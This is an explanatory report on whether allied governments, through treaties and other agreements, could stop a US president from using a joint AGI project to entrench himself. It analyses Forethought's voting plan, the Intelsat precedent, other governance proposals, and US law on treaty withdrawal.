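# Treaties and allied agreements as limits on a US president's control of a joint AGI project

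## What a joint AGI project is and why allies might restrain a president

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can do. Private companies lead the effort to build it. Some authors expect governments to take over, and a few of them want the United States to do so with its allies. In a joint AGI project, several governments, including the United States, would fund and oversee the development of AGI through one shared organisation. Supporters point to shared costs and greater legitimacy. They also argue that if other governments share control, a US president may find it harder to use AGI to make himself impossible to remove from office.

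That danger is easiest to see in a project the United States runs alone. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines one under direct government control. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, and the president might not need a new law to start one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, read literally, lets the executive branch control the distribution of scarce supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government could then monopolise the computing power that large training runs need, though she adds that its ability to do so is open to dispute.

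Hastings-Woodhouse wants checks inside such a project. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over key decisions such as training a new model. Internal auditors would examine how the project handles risk, staff would have a protected channel for dissent, and a separate division would prepare for an internal power grab. But most of these people would work in the executive branch, where the president chooses the senior officials and can dismiss most of them. If he tried to grab power, he would be giving orders to the people whose job was to stop him, and Congress and the courts would depend on the same people to learn what a secret project was doing.

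The Trump administration already runs its AI policy through officials of this kind. In October 2026 the president put his director of national intelligence in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI), according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A month later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down his differences with the commerce secretary over chip exports, saying officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is proper, since cabinet officers are there to carry out the president's policy, but it means an independent check has to come from people who do not work for him. Allied ministers answer to their own parliaments and voters, and a US president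 cannot fire them.

Whether allies could stop a president depends in large part on who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, so a president who held a complete copy and the data centres to run it could continue without his partners, whatever the agreement required. Sharing the weights among governments increases the risk of theft, because each additional holder is another target. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help.

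### The coalition argument

The most explicit case for allied restraint is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought. Under its definition, AGI must be able to do the work of the relevant humans, at any level of expertise, and do it more cheaply than they can. An international project is one that several governments sponsor and "meaningfully" oversee, so a scheme in which allies paid in and received access but had no say over development would not qualify.

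Forethought claims that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because its members will probably insist on checks and balances when they set the project up. One reason is that each country will fear that the others might disempower it. Another is that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want to be one than a single leader picked at random.

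A simple calculation shows how strong the point about the median could be. Suppose that one democratic leader in ten would seize lasting power if AGI made it possible, and that whether one leader would do so is independent of whether the others would. A project under one leader then carries a 10% risk of such a seizure. Forethought proposes nine founding members, meaning governments that set up the project and hold votes from the start. If their nine leaders decided by majority, with one vote each, a seizure would require at least five leaders willing to take part, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,100.

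The figure of one in ten is invented, and the result depends on assumptions that would hold less well in a real project. Countries do not choose their leaders independently, because the same economic shocks and political movements affect many democracies at once. A leader who had never thought of ruling without limit might also consider it once AGI made it possible. Most importantly, the median leader protects the project only where the median leader decides. Forethought's proposal would give the United States 52% of the votes and require wider consent only for major decisions, so the American president would be the median on everything else.

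Mutual fear may not be enough to secure strong safeguards. Forethought expects allies to join because they would otherwise have almost no control over AGI and might lose all power to whoever built it. A government in that position will want checks on Washington but will be reluctant to walk away if Washington refuses, so it may settle for weak ones. Forethought suggests that the other democracies form a bloc before they open talks with the United States, which would improve their bargaining position. Even then, the argument applies only to what members write into the initial agreement, while the United States still needs their money, talent and chip-making equipment. It does not show that the safeguards would hold once AGI existed and the United States no longer needed its allies. Forethought proposes kill switches and divided encryption of the weights in case the United States seized the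 data centres.

Forethought wants the joint project to have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a time, so that its managers can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking them. It expects a joint project to constrain any one country more than a purely American government project would, but also to be more bureaucratic and harder to keep secure. It lists concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of a joint project compared with regulated private companies. An allied project with weak checks could therefore leave a president with more power than he would have if several companies were still competing. Forethought supports the idea only tentatively, and this risk is one of its stated reasons for hesitating.

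Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, is more doubtful that foreign ties can restrain a president. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns. Users in allied countries also lost access, and Leicht says the government had not seriously considered the effect on them. He concludes that no interdependence or economic incentive "truly binds" an administration that claims supreme executive power while Congress does nothing. He still thinks mutual dependence is the allies' best hope, short of building their own frontier systems. The episode is an imperfect test of a joint project, because the allies were customers with no vote in the decision, no share of the weights, and no agreement obliging the president to consult them. A joint project would be meant to give them these things, but their value would depend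 first on the kind of agreement that provides them.

### The four kinds of agreement

International lawyers use "treaty" for almost any binding written agreement between states. US law uses the word more narrowly and recognises other forms of international agreement. *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) describes these forms.

An Article II treaty, named after the part of the Constitution that governs it, needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present before the president can ratify it. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, the basis of NATO, is an example. A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary act of Congress, passed before or after the negotiations. The United States had an air services agreement of this kind with South Africa until 1986, when Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and instructed the secretary of state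 to terminate it, and the administration complied. Allies in an AGI project would want Congress to do the opposite and keep a president from leaving an agreement.

A sole executive agreement is also binding, but the president makes it on his own constitutional authority, without a vote in either chamber. Franklin Roosevelt did so in 1933, when he recognised the Soviet government and settled some financial claims between the two countries. Presidents also make executive agreements under the authority of an earlier treaty, in which case the terms of that treaty matter. Executive agreements of all types far outnumber Article II treaties.

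A political commitment is an international promise with no legal force, so breaking one does not violate international law, though it may bring diplomatic retaliation. The Obama administration treated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, although some observers argued that a later UN Security Council resolution had made parts of it binding.

The legal form of an AGI agreement matters to allies partly because it determines who in Washington, besides the president, has a stake in the project. A treaty would need the approval of two thirds of the Senate, and a congressional-executive agreement would need a majority of both houses. Some of the members who approved the project might later defend it. A president could set one up faster by sole executive agreement, but the Congressional Research Service finds it generally accepted that a president can end alone any agreement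 he had the power to make alone. Scholars disagree about whether he can also do this with agreements that the Senate or Congress approved, and the courts have declined to settle the question, most famously in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979).

### Withdrawal and breach

A president who wants to be free of an agreement can formally withdraw the United States from it or remain a party and disobey it. Withdrawal normally requires giving notice under the agreement's terms, and many agreements set a notice period during which the country is still bound. President Trump announced in June 2017 that he would withdraw the United States from the Paris Agreement on climate change, but the agreement's terms did not allow withdrawal to take effect before November 2020. The United States therefore remained a party for more than three years after the announcement.

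Breach means failing to do what an agreement requires while remaining a party to it. In a joint AGI project, a president might send troops to keep allied inspectors out of the American data centres, or order engineers to train a model that the other members had voted down. He would not have given notice of withdrawal, and the American delegate could still attend board meetings. US law will not necessarily prevent a breach. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the president and Congress could restore sanctions on Iran even if doing so violated international law.

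The distinction between withdrawing from an agreement and violating it matters because a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other. A statute that forbids withdrawal doesn't stop a president from staying in and violating the agreement, unless it also requires him to comply. A long notice period delays a lawful exit, but a president who has decided to seize the weights has no reason to wait for it to end. Under international law, a serious enough breach can entitle the injured parties to withdraw, but allies who joined to oversee the project would gain little by leaving it.

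### The position in late 2026

By early December 2026 no government had announced a joint AGI project that included the United States. The closest equivalent was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory that France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched on 2 December. It is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* puts its resources at more than €1 billion, including computing time and engineering support. The founders are also considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 graphics processors running continuously. The research programme covers models of the physical world, learning methods and simulation, with no stated aim of building AGI. Forethought lists a rival allied programme among the threats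 that could win better terms from Washington, but EFAI is still too small to serve as one.

American cooperation with allies on AI has focused on supply chains. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) describes promises to protect critical technology and infrastructure, and working groups on policy and security. The article describes no role for the partners in deciding how American companies or agencies develop AI. According to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*, leaders at the G7 summit in June had discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Such access would improve allies' position as customers but would not give them oversight.

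Canada, France and four other states have gone further, joining ten AI companies in a "Paris call for AI safety and security" that covers independent testing, early warnings and shutting systems down when they go wrong. The United States did not sign it, and according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, nobody has yet explained how the signatories will enforce it.

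The White House has an accord on advanced AI, but it is with companies, and allied governments have no role in it. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of large AI firms signed a voluntary document that he called morally binding. The firms have since promised to create internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority will receive the audit reports or impose penalties.

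The president's statements suggest that he would not favour shared control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed global rules that might constrain AI. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that the next day he said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though he admitted that he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers. Forethought's design, by contrast, would put half of the joint project's data centres outside the United States.

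## What published proposals would let allies decide

The most detailed plan for sharing control of AGI is one the philosopher William MacAskill wrote for Forethought in January 2026. It proposes nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, whose intelligence services already share secrets: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which have companies the semiconductor industry depends on. Taiwan is just as important to the industry, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Taiwan and China could still pay to join as ordinary members.

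Members would vote in proportion to their ownership shares in the project. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. A further 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have neither attacked a member nor trained very large models without permission. Half of this 10% would be divided equally among them and half according to population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages, to other countries and to companies, to pay for successive training runs. Companies would earn a share of the profits but have no votes.

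Each country that put up more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors. The plan does not specify how the eight allied founders would split the 15%. Equal shares would give each of them just under 1.9%, enough for a seat, but a split by size of economy would probably leave New Zealand without one.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block any of them alone. A major decision would need two thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. The appendix to the plan is a draft treaty in plain English, with nine kinds of major decision:

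- which company develops AGI for the project
- what limits apply to the written principles that the AI is trained to follow
- when to deploy a model
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to turn away an applicant that is willing to invest and obey the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

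Some of these decisions directly affect a president's personal power. Forethought wants the limits on the AI's principles to prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. Allies who feared that a president would misuse a new model could also vote against deploying it. However, the list doesn't cover how member governments use a model after the project deploys it. It also leaves out budgets, senior appointments and the start of a training run, so the American majority would decide those. Allies would have some indirect influence over training, because the project's general safety policy would need two thirds of the votes.

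The ban on rival projects has a larger gap. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations (the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs) unless the project approved. Under the draft, neither granting approval nor changing the threshold is a major decision. Read literally, this would let the United States use its own majority to give itself permission to train a separate model outside the project. It would still have to accept oversight to verify that the model could not do much to automate AI research, but the allies would have no vote on deploying it.

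### Counting the votes

The United States would start with 52 points out of 100 and need 66.7 to pass a major decision, leaving it 14.7 short. The eight allied founders would hold 15, just enough if all of them agreed. The United States could instead get the points from countries in good standing and later buyers, which would hold another 33. To block a decision on votes alone, opponents would have to withhold more than 33.3 of the 48 points that the United States does not own, which the allied founders could not do by themselves.

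This assumes that every share carries a vote, but shares bought by companies would not. Forethought does not specify whether non-voting shares count towards the total from which the two thirds is calculated. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, and would pass the two-thirds test by itself. It would reach exactly two thirds if companies bought 22%, since 52 is two thirds of 78.

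The United States could also hold two thirds of the voting equity on the first day. The project would sell the 23% in stages, and before the first sale the United States would own 52 of the 77 points of voting equity already allotted. It would fall below two thirds only after other countries had bought more than one point.

If shares without votes stay in the total, company purchases have the opposite effect, because they leave fewer votes that the United States could draw on for support. The plan is also unclear about whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. Depending on how the treaty settled these two points, the United States could need no allied support, or the support of nearly every allied founder.

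| Who votes and how the project counts | US share of votes | What the US still needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points carry votes | 52.0% | 14.7 of the other 48 points |
| Companies hold 23 points, which stay in the total | 52.0% | 14.7 of the other 25 voting points |
| Companies hold 23 points, which drop out of the total | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Neither the companies' 23 points nor the 10 for countries in good standing carry votes, and both stay in the total | 52.0% | 14.7 of the allied founders' 15 points |
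| Neither carries votes, and both drop out of the total | 77.6% | Nothing |

The founders' test does not depend on how the equity is divided. The United States counts as one founder, so it would need the support of five of the eight allies for any major decision, including one to make the AI loyal to the president. Any four allies could block such a decision.

But the draft treaty omits the founders' test and requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions. This is probably an oversight in a work-in-progress note, since the main text includes the test and presents the rules for major decisions as a real constraint on American power. The omission would matter a great deal if governments used the draft as their starting point. Amending the treaty is itself a major decision, so if the United States held two thirds of the votes, it could rewrite the agreement alone, and a president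 would not need to leave or break it.

Even with the founders' test, the allies could block the project from acting but could not make it act. Enforcing the agreements is a major decision, and everyone except the United States would together have at most 48 points, so a president who broke the treaty could have his own delegate veto the response. The draft includes a promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty "or to persecute people on its own soil". A president trying to seize power would be likely to break this kind of rule, and the allies could not enforce it against him by a vote.

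The draft has no withdrawal clause, so it sets no notice period for a US exit and no terms for the American equity or the computers on American soil. It does make the project the owner of the models, and the kill switches and divided weights are meant to guard against an outright American seizure. The treaty would also be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, so the allies might have to renegotiate when the United States needed them least.

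### The original Intelsat

The plan draws heavily on Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat's members shared power. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. COMSAT, a private company the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the system. A committee of members governed Intelsat, with votes in proportion to their expected use of the system.

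The founders estimated use from international and long-distance domestic telephone traffic. Including domestic calls raised the American figure because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and a cap on new members' votes guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%, so it could always block a decision.

The United States also needed 12.5 points from other members for fourteen important kinds of decision, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. For decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

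The 2026 plan would give allies almost the same weight as Intelsat's interim agreements did. Under those agreements, the United States needed 12.5 of the 39.9 points held by other members, or about 31%. In the AGI project it would need 14.7 of 48, also about 31%, if all the equity carried votes. Intelsat's members made most of their decisions unanimously, perhaps because the United States compromised to keep its partners content, or because the partners saw little point in opposing a country with a guaranteed majority.

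The allies accepted these terms partly because the interim agreements obliged the United States to convene talks on permanent ones. Negotiations began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share at 40% however much the country used the system, so the United States could no longer win a weighted vote alone. Management passed from COMSAT to Intelsat in a transition that lasted until 1979. Three bodies replaced the single committee, including an assembly in which each country had one vote. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems. The interim agreements had prohibited such systems, and the United States had wanted to keep the ban.

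This is encouraging for allies, because the United States promised to renegotiate and then gave up its majority, but the circumstances made that easier. Forethought found that all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and that the US negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. The negotiators cared most about early choices, especially the type of satellite, and were willing to have less influence later. The United States also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their territory. In an AGI project the American lead might grow, and Forethought accepts that Washington would then be less willing to give up later influence in return for early control.

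The interim agreements took effect on 20 August 1964, the day they opened for signature, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). That left no time for the Senate to consent to them as an Article II treaty after signature, though a 1962 act of Congress had already called for a global system built with other countries. Allies who want an AGI project to start quickly might choose a similar route, but fewer senators would then have a stake in the project.

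Members could leave Intelsat easily under its definitive agreements. A United Nations treaty record shows that the Republic of China, the government in Taiwan, gave notice on 10 September 1976 and that its withdrawal took effect three months later. If the same period applied to the United States, a president could have withdrawn the country just as quickly. Intelsat still remained an intergovernmental organisation until its privatisation in 2001. Because the law did little to keep members in, they probably stayed because the network was useful to them.

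### Proposals without allied votes

Other proposals would give allies influence over an AGI project but no votes in it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would fund the largest training runs. Belfield considers making decisions by consensus, by one vote per country, or by votes that partly reflect each country's funding contribution. He argues that all three would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore thinks it more likely that the US government would decide and that the other partners would be "notified or consulted".

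Under this arrangement, allies could negotiate conditions before joining, object to decisions, and leave, but they could not block anything. Belfield expects the threat of departure to keep the United States within limits that most of its partners can accept. The threat would give allies some influence early on, because he wants the project to begin with a pilot and then raise its spending in steps. Every year or two, members would decide whether to fund a new computing cluster, and allies could withhold their money each time. They would lose that leverage once the project had a system powerful enough that the United States no longer needed the next cluster.

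Belfield ranks an international project above both a private and a national one for resistance to misuse, which for him includes using AI to concentrate power or erode democracy. One of his reasons is that an international project would have several decision-makers, but this reason is much weaker if the US government makes the final decisions. Another is that a project with foreign partners must produce, share and discuss evidence, which would make it harder for a leader to take a dangerous step in secret. This consultation could give Congress and the courts early warning of what a president was doing, but they would still have to act to stop it.

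The partnership has no rules for an American withdrawal or an American takeover. Its clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them, so a president could shut the allies out without moving any equipment. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, is a precedent. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave it research and some of their scientists, but had no part in its decisions and could not get access to the bomb after the war.

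An older proposal relied on location. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed giving a single international laboratory a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. A treaty would create the laboratory, possibly with both the United States and China as sponsors, on neutral ground such as Singapore. Everyone else would have to keep each training run below 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit in the 2026 plan. This was strict even in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which by Belfield's figure took about 20 times as many operations to train.

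Staff at the laboratory proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues would work outside American territory, where a president could not simply send in federal agents. Members that broke the rules would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. But the proposal has no withdrawal clause, and it has no voting rule, so readers cannot tell what an ally could block. Hausenloy and colleagues did not try to work out the legislation or judge whether governments would accept the idea.

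The weak point is enforcement, which each government would carry out at home by ordering cloud computing companies to refuse large training runs. Members would check on one another, but in the United States the order would come from the government that the treaty was meant to restrain. A president who wanted to restart American development could stop enforcing the ban. He would lack the laboratory's latest models but would still have the country's data centres and many of its engineers.

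### Foreign shareholders

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI to one or more companies that sell shares to investors worldwide. Foreign governments could invest alongside pension funds and private individuals, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. He thinks property rights may be sturdier than a new institution designed for AGI, because courts, investors and officials already understand them. Rich and influential shareholders would also have a personal reason to oppose a government that tried to seize the company.

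A foreign government's influence would depend on the type of share it owned. In Bostrom's illustrative example, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has ten and a class C share has 1,000. If 1% of the shares were class C and the rest were class A, the class C owners would have 91% of the votes. A country could therefore own 20% of the company in class A shares and have very little say in it. Bostrom suggests that the US government could offer class C shares to countries that agree to restrict exports of AI technology.

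Besides voting their shares, other governments could regulate the company's products in their own markets and put diplomatic pressure on Washington. They could sue in American courts if the company had a legal duty to serve the public and breached it. Any treaties that accompanied the scheme might give them further remedies, and as a last resort they could seize data centres on their own territory. None of these powers would let allies veto a decision by the US government, which could halt the company's research altogether or forbid it to release a product.

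Under Bostrom's proposal, the nearest equivalent to a president's withdrawal would be expropriation, in which the government takes the company or forces foreign shareholders to sell, because there would be no joint project to leave. Bostrom wants American leaders to promise not to do this or impose special taxes on the company, and to repeat the promise from time to time. Ideally laws and treaties would back the promise, though he thinks an informal pledge would be better than nothing. The company could also keep some of its computers and intellectual property abroad, so that a seizure at home would not capture everything.

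Bostrom sees his scheme as safer from seizure than a project modelled on Intelsat, because private investors would defend it. The 2026 plan could gain some of this protection by selling equity to companies, but if the project then counted only voting shares, those sales could give the United States its two thirds. Investors might also fail to prevent a seizure. Bostrom points out that American arms manufacturers protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts. But an AGI company would employ few people for its size and might be blamed for mass unemployment, so it could be a tempting target for politicians.

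A president might not need to seize the company. The US government already has extensive control over arms manufacturers without owning them. It is their main customer, it can place its own staff in their plants, and under the Defense Production Act it can make them put its orders first. It can also restrict foreign investors' voting rights on security grounds. Export controls, which it used to shut down Fable 5, do not depend on who owns the company either. A president could use the same powers over an AGI company without taking any foreign shareholder's property.

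## How a president can end an international agreement

The US Constitution has a procedure for making treaties but none for ending them. Presidents and Congress have had to settle the matter themselves, and over two centuries most of the power to end treaties has passed to the president. If allies joined an AGI project by treaty, no clause in the Constitution would stop the president from withdrawing from the treaty alone.

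### From shared power to presidential power

The argument began in 1793, under George Washington, when Alexander Hamilton claimed that a president could suspend a treaty alone. James Madison replied that a president had no more right to suspend a treaty than to suspend any other law. Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, and Thomas Jefferson concluded that only the legislature could end a treaty. Later commentators have mostly treated the statute as an oddity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). The statute was Congress's only attempt to end a treaty without having the president notify the other side, and it was one of a set of measures authorising limited hostilities against France.

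For most of the 19th century, presidents and Congress acted together to end treaties. In 1846 Congress authorised President Polk, at his request, to end a treaty with Britain over the Oregon territory. In 1855 the Senate alone authorised President Pierce to end a navigation treaty with Denmark. In 1864, after Confederate raids from Canada, President Lincoln acted first, giving Britain notice that he would end an agreement on the Great Lakes. Congress approved his action the following February, after a fierce Senate debate about whether he had exceeded his powers.

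William McKinley became the first president to end treaty commitments without any involvement by Congress when he terminated parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland in 1899. In 1909, an internal executive branch memorandum still described joint action with Congress as the more "effective and unquestionable" method. But unilateral termination became more common under Franklin Roosevelt, and it was normal by the end of the twentieth century.

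Many of the agreements that presidents have ended alone were ones few people would fight over. *Authority to Withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement* (2018), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), lists examples from 1899 to 2016, including tax treaties with Malta and Sweden and a treaty on tuna fishing in the South Pacific. The executive branch treats OLC's legal opinions as binding on itself. OLC infers from these cases, and from the usual lack of protest in Congress, that there can be no serious doubt about the president's power to withdraw alone. The cases are weaker evidence about a treaty that many senators wanted to keep. However, presidents have also ended major security treaties alone, and the Congressional Research Service found that before 2023 Congress had never opposed a particular withdrawal by law or resolution.

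### Goldwater v. Carter

The Supreme Court came closest to settling whether a president can end a treaty without Congress in 1979. On 15 December 1978 President Carter had announced that he would recognise the People's Republic of China and, on 1 January 1980, end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan. The treaty allowed either side to end it with a year's notice, which Carter gave. Seven senators, led by Barry Goldwater, and eight members of the House of Representatives asked a federal court to declare the termination void unless the Senate or both houses approved it.

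In October 1979 the district court ruled for the plaintiffs, holding that the notice needed the approval of either two thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses. It also issued an injunction against the secretary of state, according to Oxford University Press' *Goldwater v. Carter*. The appeals court heard the case on 13 November and reversed the decision on 30 November. It rejected the view that only politicians could settle the dispute, and ruled that Carter had acted within his authority.

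The U.S. Supreme Court issued its order in *Goldwater v. Carter* on 13 December 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty was due to end. Without hearing oral argument, the Court vacated the appeals court's judgment and sent the case back with instructions to dismiss the complaint. Six of the nine justices supported this result, but they did not agree on why.

Justice Rehnquist, writing for himself and three others, thought the case raised a political question, one that courts must leave to the president or Congress. The Constitution gives the Senate a role in making treaties but no stated role in ending them, and he thought different treaties might call for different procedures. The case also concerned foreign relations, specifically a promise to defend another country by force. Finally, the dispute was between two branches that had their own means of defending themselves. Congress,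 for example, could withhold money or regulate foreign trade.

Justice Powell voted to dismiss the case because it had come too early. The Senate had considered a resolution requiring its approval to end any mutual defence treaty, but had not held a final vote. Powell thought the Court should not challenge the president when Congress had chosen not to. But he rejected Rehnquist's reasoning. He argued that it would also keep the courts out of a dispute in which a president signed a defence treaty and announced that it would take effect even though the Senate had rejected it, a question the Constitution plainly answers. Powell thought that if Congress had formally challenged Carter, the Court would have had a duty to decide.

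Thurgood Marshall supported the dismissal without giving a reason. Justices Blackmun and White wanted to hear the case in full. Only Justice Brennan thought that Carter had acted lawfully. His narrow reason was that the president alone decides which foreign governments to recognise, and the defence treaty depended on recognising Taiwan's government as the government of China.

The treaty ended on schedule, so in practice Carter won. But the U.S. Supreme Court did not rule that he had the power to end it, and it vacated the appeals court's judgment, which was the only ruling that he had it. When judges refuse to decide, the president's notice takes effect. Other governments will normally accept the notice, because under international law a head of state can speak for the country. A president could therefore leave an AGI project without winning in court, as long as the courts dismissed the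 case or took longer than the notice period to decide it.

Rehnquist's opinion might not cover every lawsuit about an AGI project. He contrasted Goldwater's case with the one brought by the steel companies whose mills President Truman seized in 1952. The steel companies were private litigants, and the seizure had a large effect inside the United States. An American company that had bought equity in the joint project, and lost it when the president withdrew, would be more like the steel companies than like a group of senators.

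Lower courts have mostly followed Rehnquist. Representative Dennis Kucinich sued George W. Bush over his withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia. A district court dismissed the suit in 2002, holding that the courts could not resolve a dispute over ending a treaty.

### Whether a president needs approval to leave

Under the most widely accepted view, a president acting alone may withdraw from a treaty if the withdrawal is lawful under international law and neither Congress nor the Senate, in its resolution of consent, has limited it. This view appears in the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, a 2018 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* calls this the mainstream legal view. A Restatement is not law, but judges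 and government lawyers often rely on it.

Supporters of presidential power argue that the Senate consents to a withdrawal clause when it consents to the treaty, so a president who uses the clause is carrying out the treaty. They also compare treaties to senior appointments, where many officials need the Senate's approval to take office but the president can dismiss them without it.

Those who argue that a president can't end a treaty alone compare treaties to statutes. The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes both the supreme law of the land, and a president cannot repeal a statute by himself. Defenders of presidential power reply that the clause was meant to place federal law above state law, and that treaties differ from statutes. For instance, Congress can pass a statute over the president's veto, but it can't ratify a treaty if he refuses.

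In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018), Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, proposes a different rule, which he calls the "mirror principle." Under this rule, leaving an agreement should require as much participation by Congress as joining it did, except in unusual circumstances. A president could end an agreement alone if he had lawfully made it alone, but he would need legislators to take part if the Senate or Congress had approved it.

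Koh argues that his opponents rely on little more than past practice, because the Constitution does not give the president a general power to end treaties and *Goldwater* did not create one. He also cites Rehnquist's remark that different treaties may need different procedures. If so, Koh says, a single rule allowing the president to leave every agreement must be wrong.

But for more than a century presidents have done what Koh says they may not do, usually without objection from Congress. OLC also denies that exit must follow the same process as entry, since a president can dismiss officials whose appointment required the Senate's consent. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, find the mirror principle compelling but call it untested, because no court has squarely adopted it. Allies would take a considerable risk by relying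 on a future court to adopt it.

Koh and the Restatement disagree most when Congress has set no limits on withdrawal. If the Senate consented to an AGI treaty on condition that a president could withdraw only after another vote, withdrawing without that vote would break both Koh's rule and the Restatement's. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has claimed since 2020 that such limits are unconstitutional, but the Restatement does not go that far.

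The Restatement's other condition could matter for Forethought's draft treaty, which has no withdrawal clause. Jain's *Sixty-Six at Once* describes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties' default rule for such treaties, which lets a party leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. The United States has not joined the Vienna Convention but accepts much of it as customary law. A president who left an AGI treaty without a withdrawal clause would therefore have a weaker legal case than one who used an agreed exit. This may not deter him, since presidents have acted alone to end treaties both with and without withdrawal clauses.

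Scholars also disagree about whether courts would now be willing to rule on a withdrawal. Koh thinks they would, because in a 2012 case about passports the Supreme Court described the political question doctrine as a "narrow" exception to its duty to decide cases. Nevitt and Patel find it hard to imagine judges ruling on withdrawal even if Congress had passed a law against it. A plaintiff would also need standing, meaning a concrete injury of its own that a court could remedy. For the Paris Agreement on climate change, Koh suggests landowners whose property loses value as the sea rises. An equivalent plaintiff is harder to think of for an AGI treaty, because a citizen who feared that the president would use AGI to seize power would share that fear with everyone else, and courts usually require a more particular injury.

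### Agreements that are not treaties

OLC takes the same view of congressional-executive agreements, as it told the Treasury Department in 2008 and the White House in October 2018. The White House had asked whether President Trump could leave the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) with Canada and Mexico without going back to Congress, which had approved it by statute in 1993. NAFTA allowed a member to leave on six months' notice. OLC replied that where Congress approves an agreement with an exit procedure and sets no limit on its use, the president may use that procedure alone.

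The main objection was that Congress had approved NAFTA by statute, so only another statute could undo it. OLC answered that the agreement between the three countries was separate from the statute approving it, so the president could end the agreement without repealing the statute. Another objection was that the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign trade. OLC replied that presidents had already ended many commercial treaties alone.

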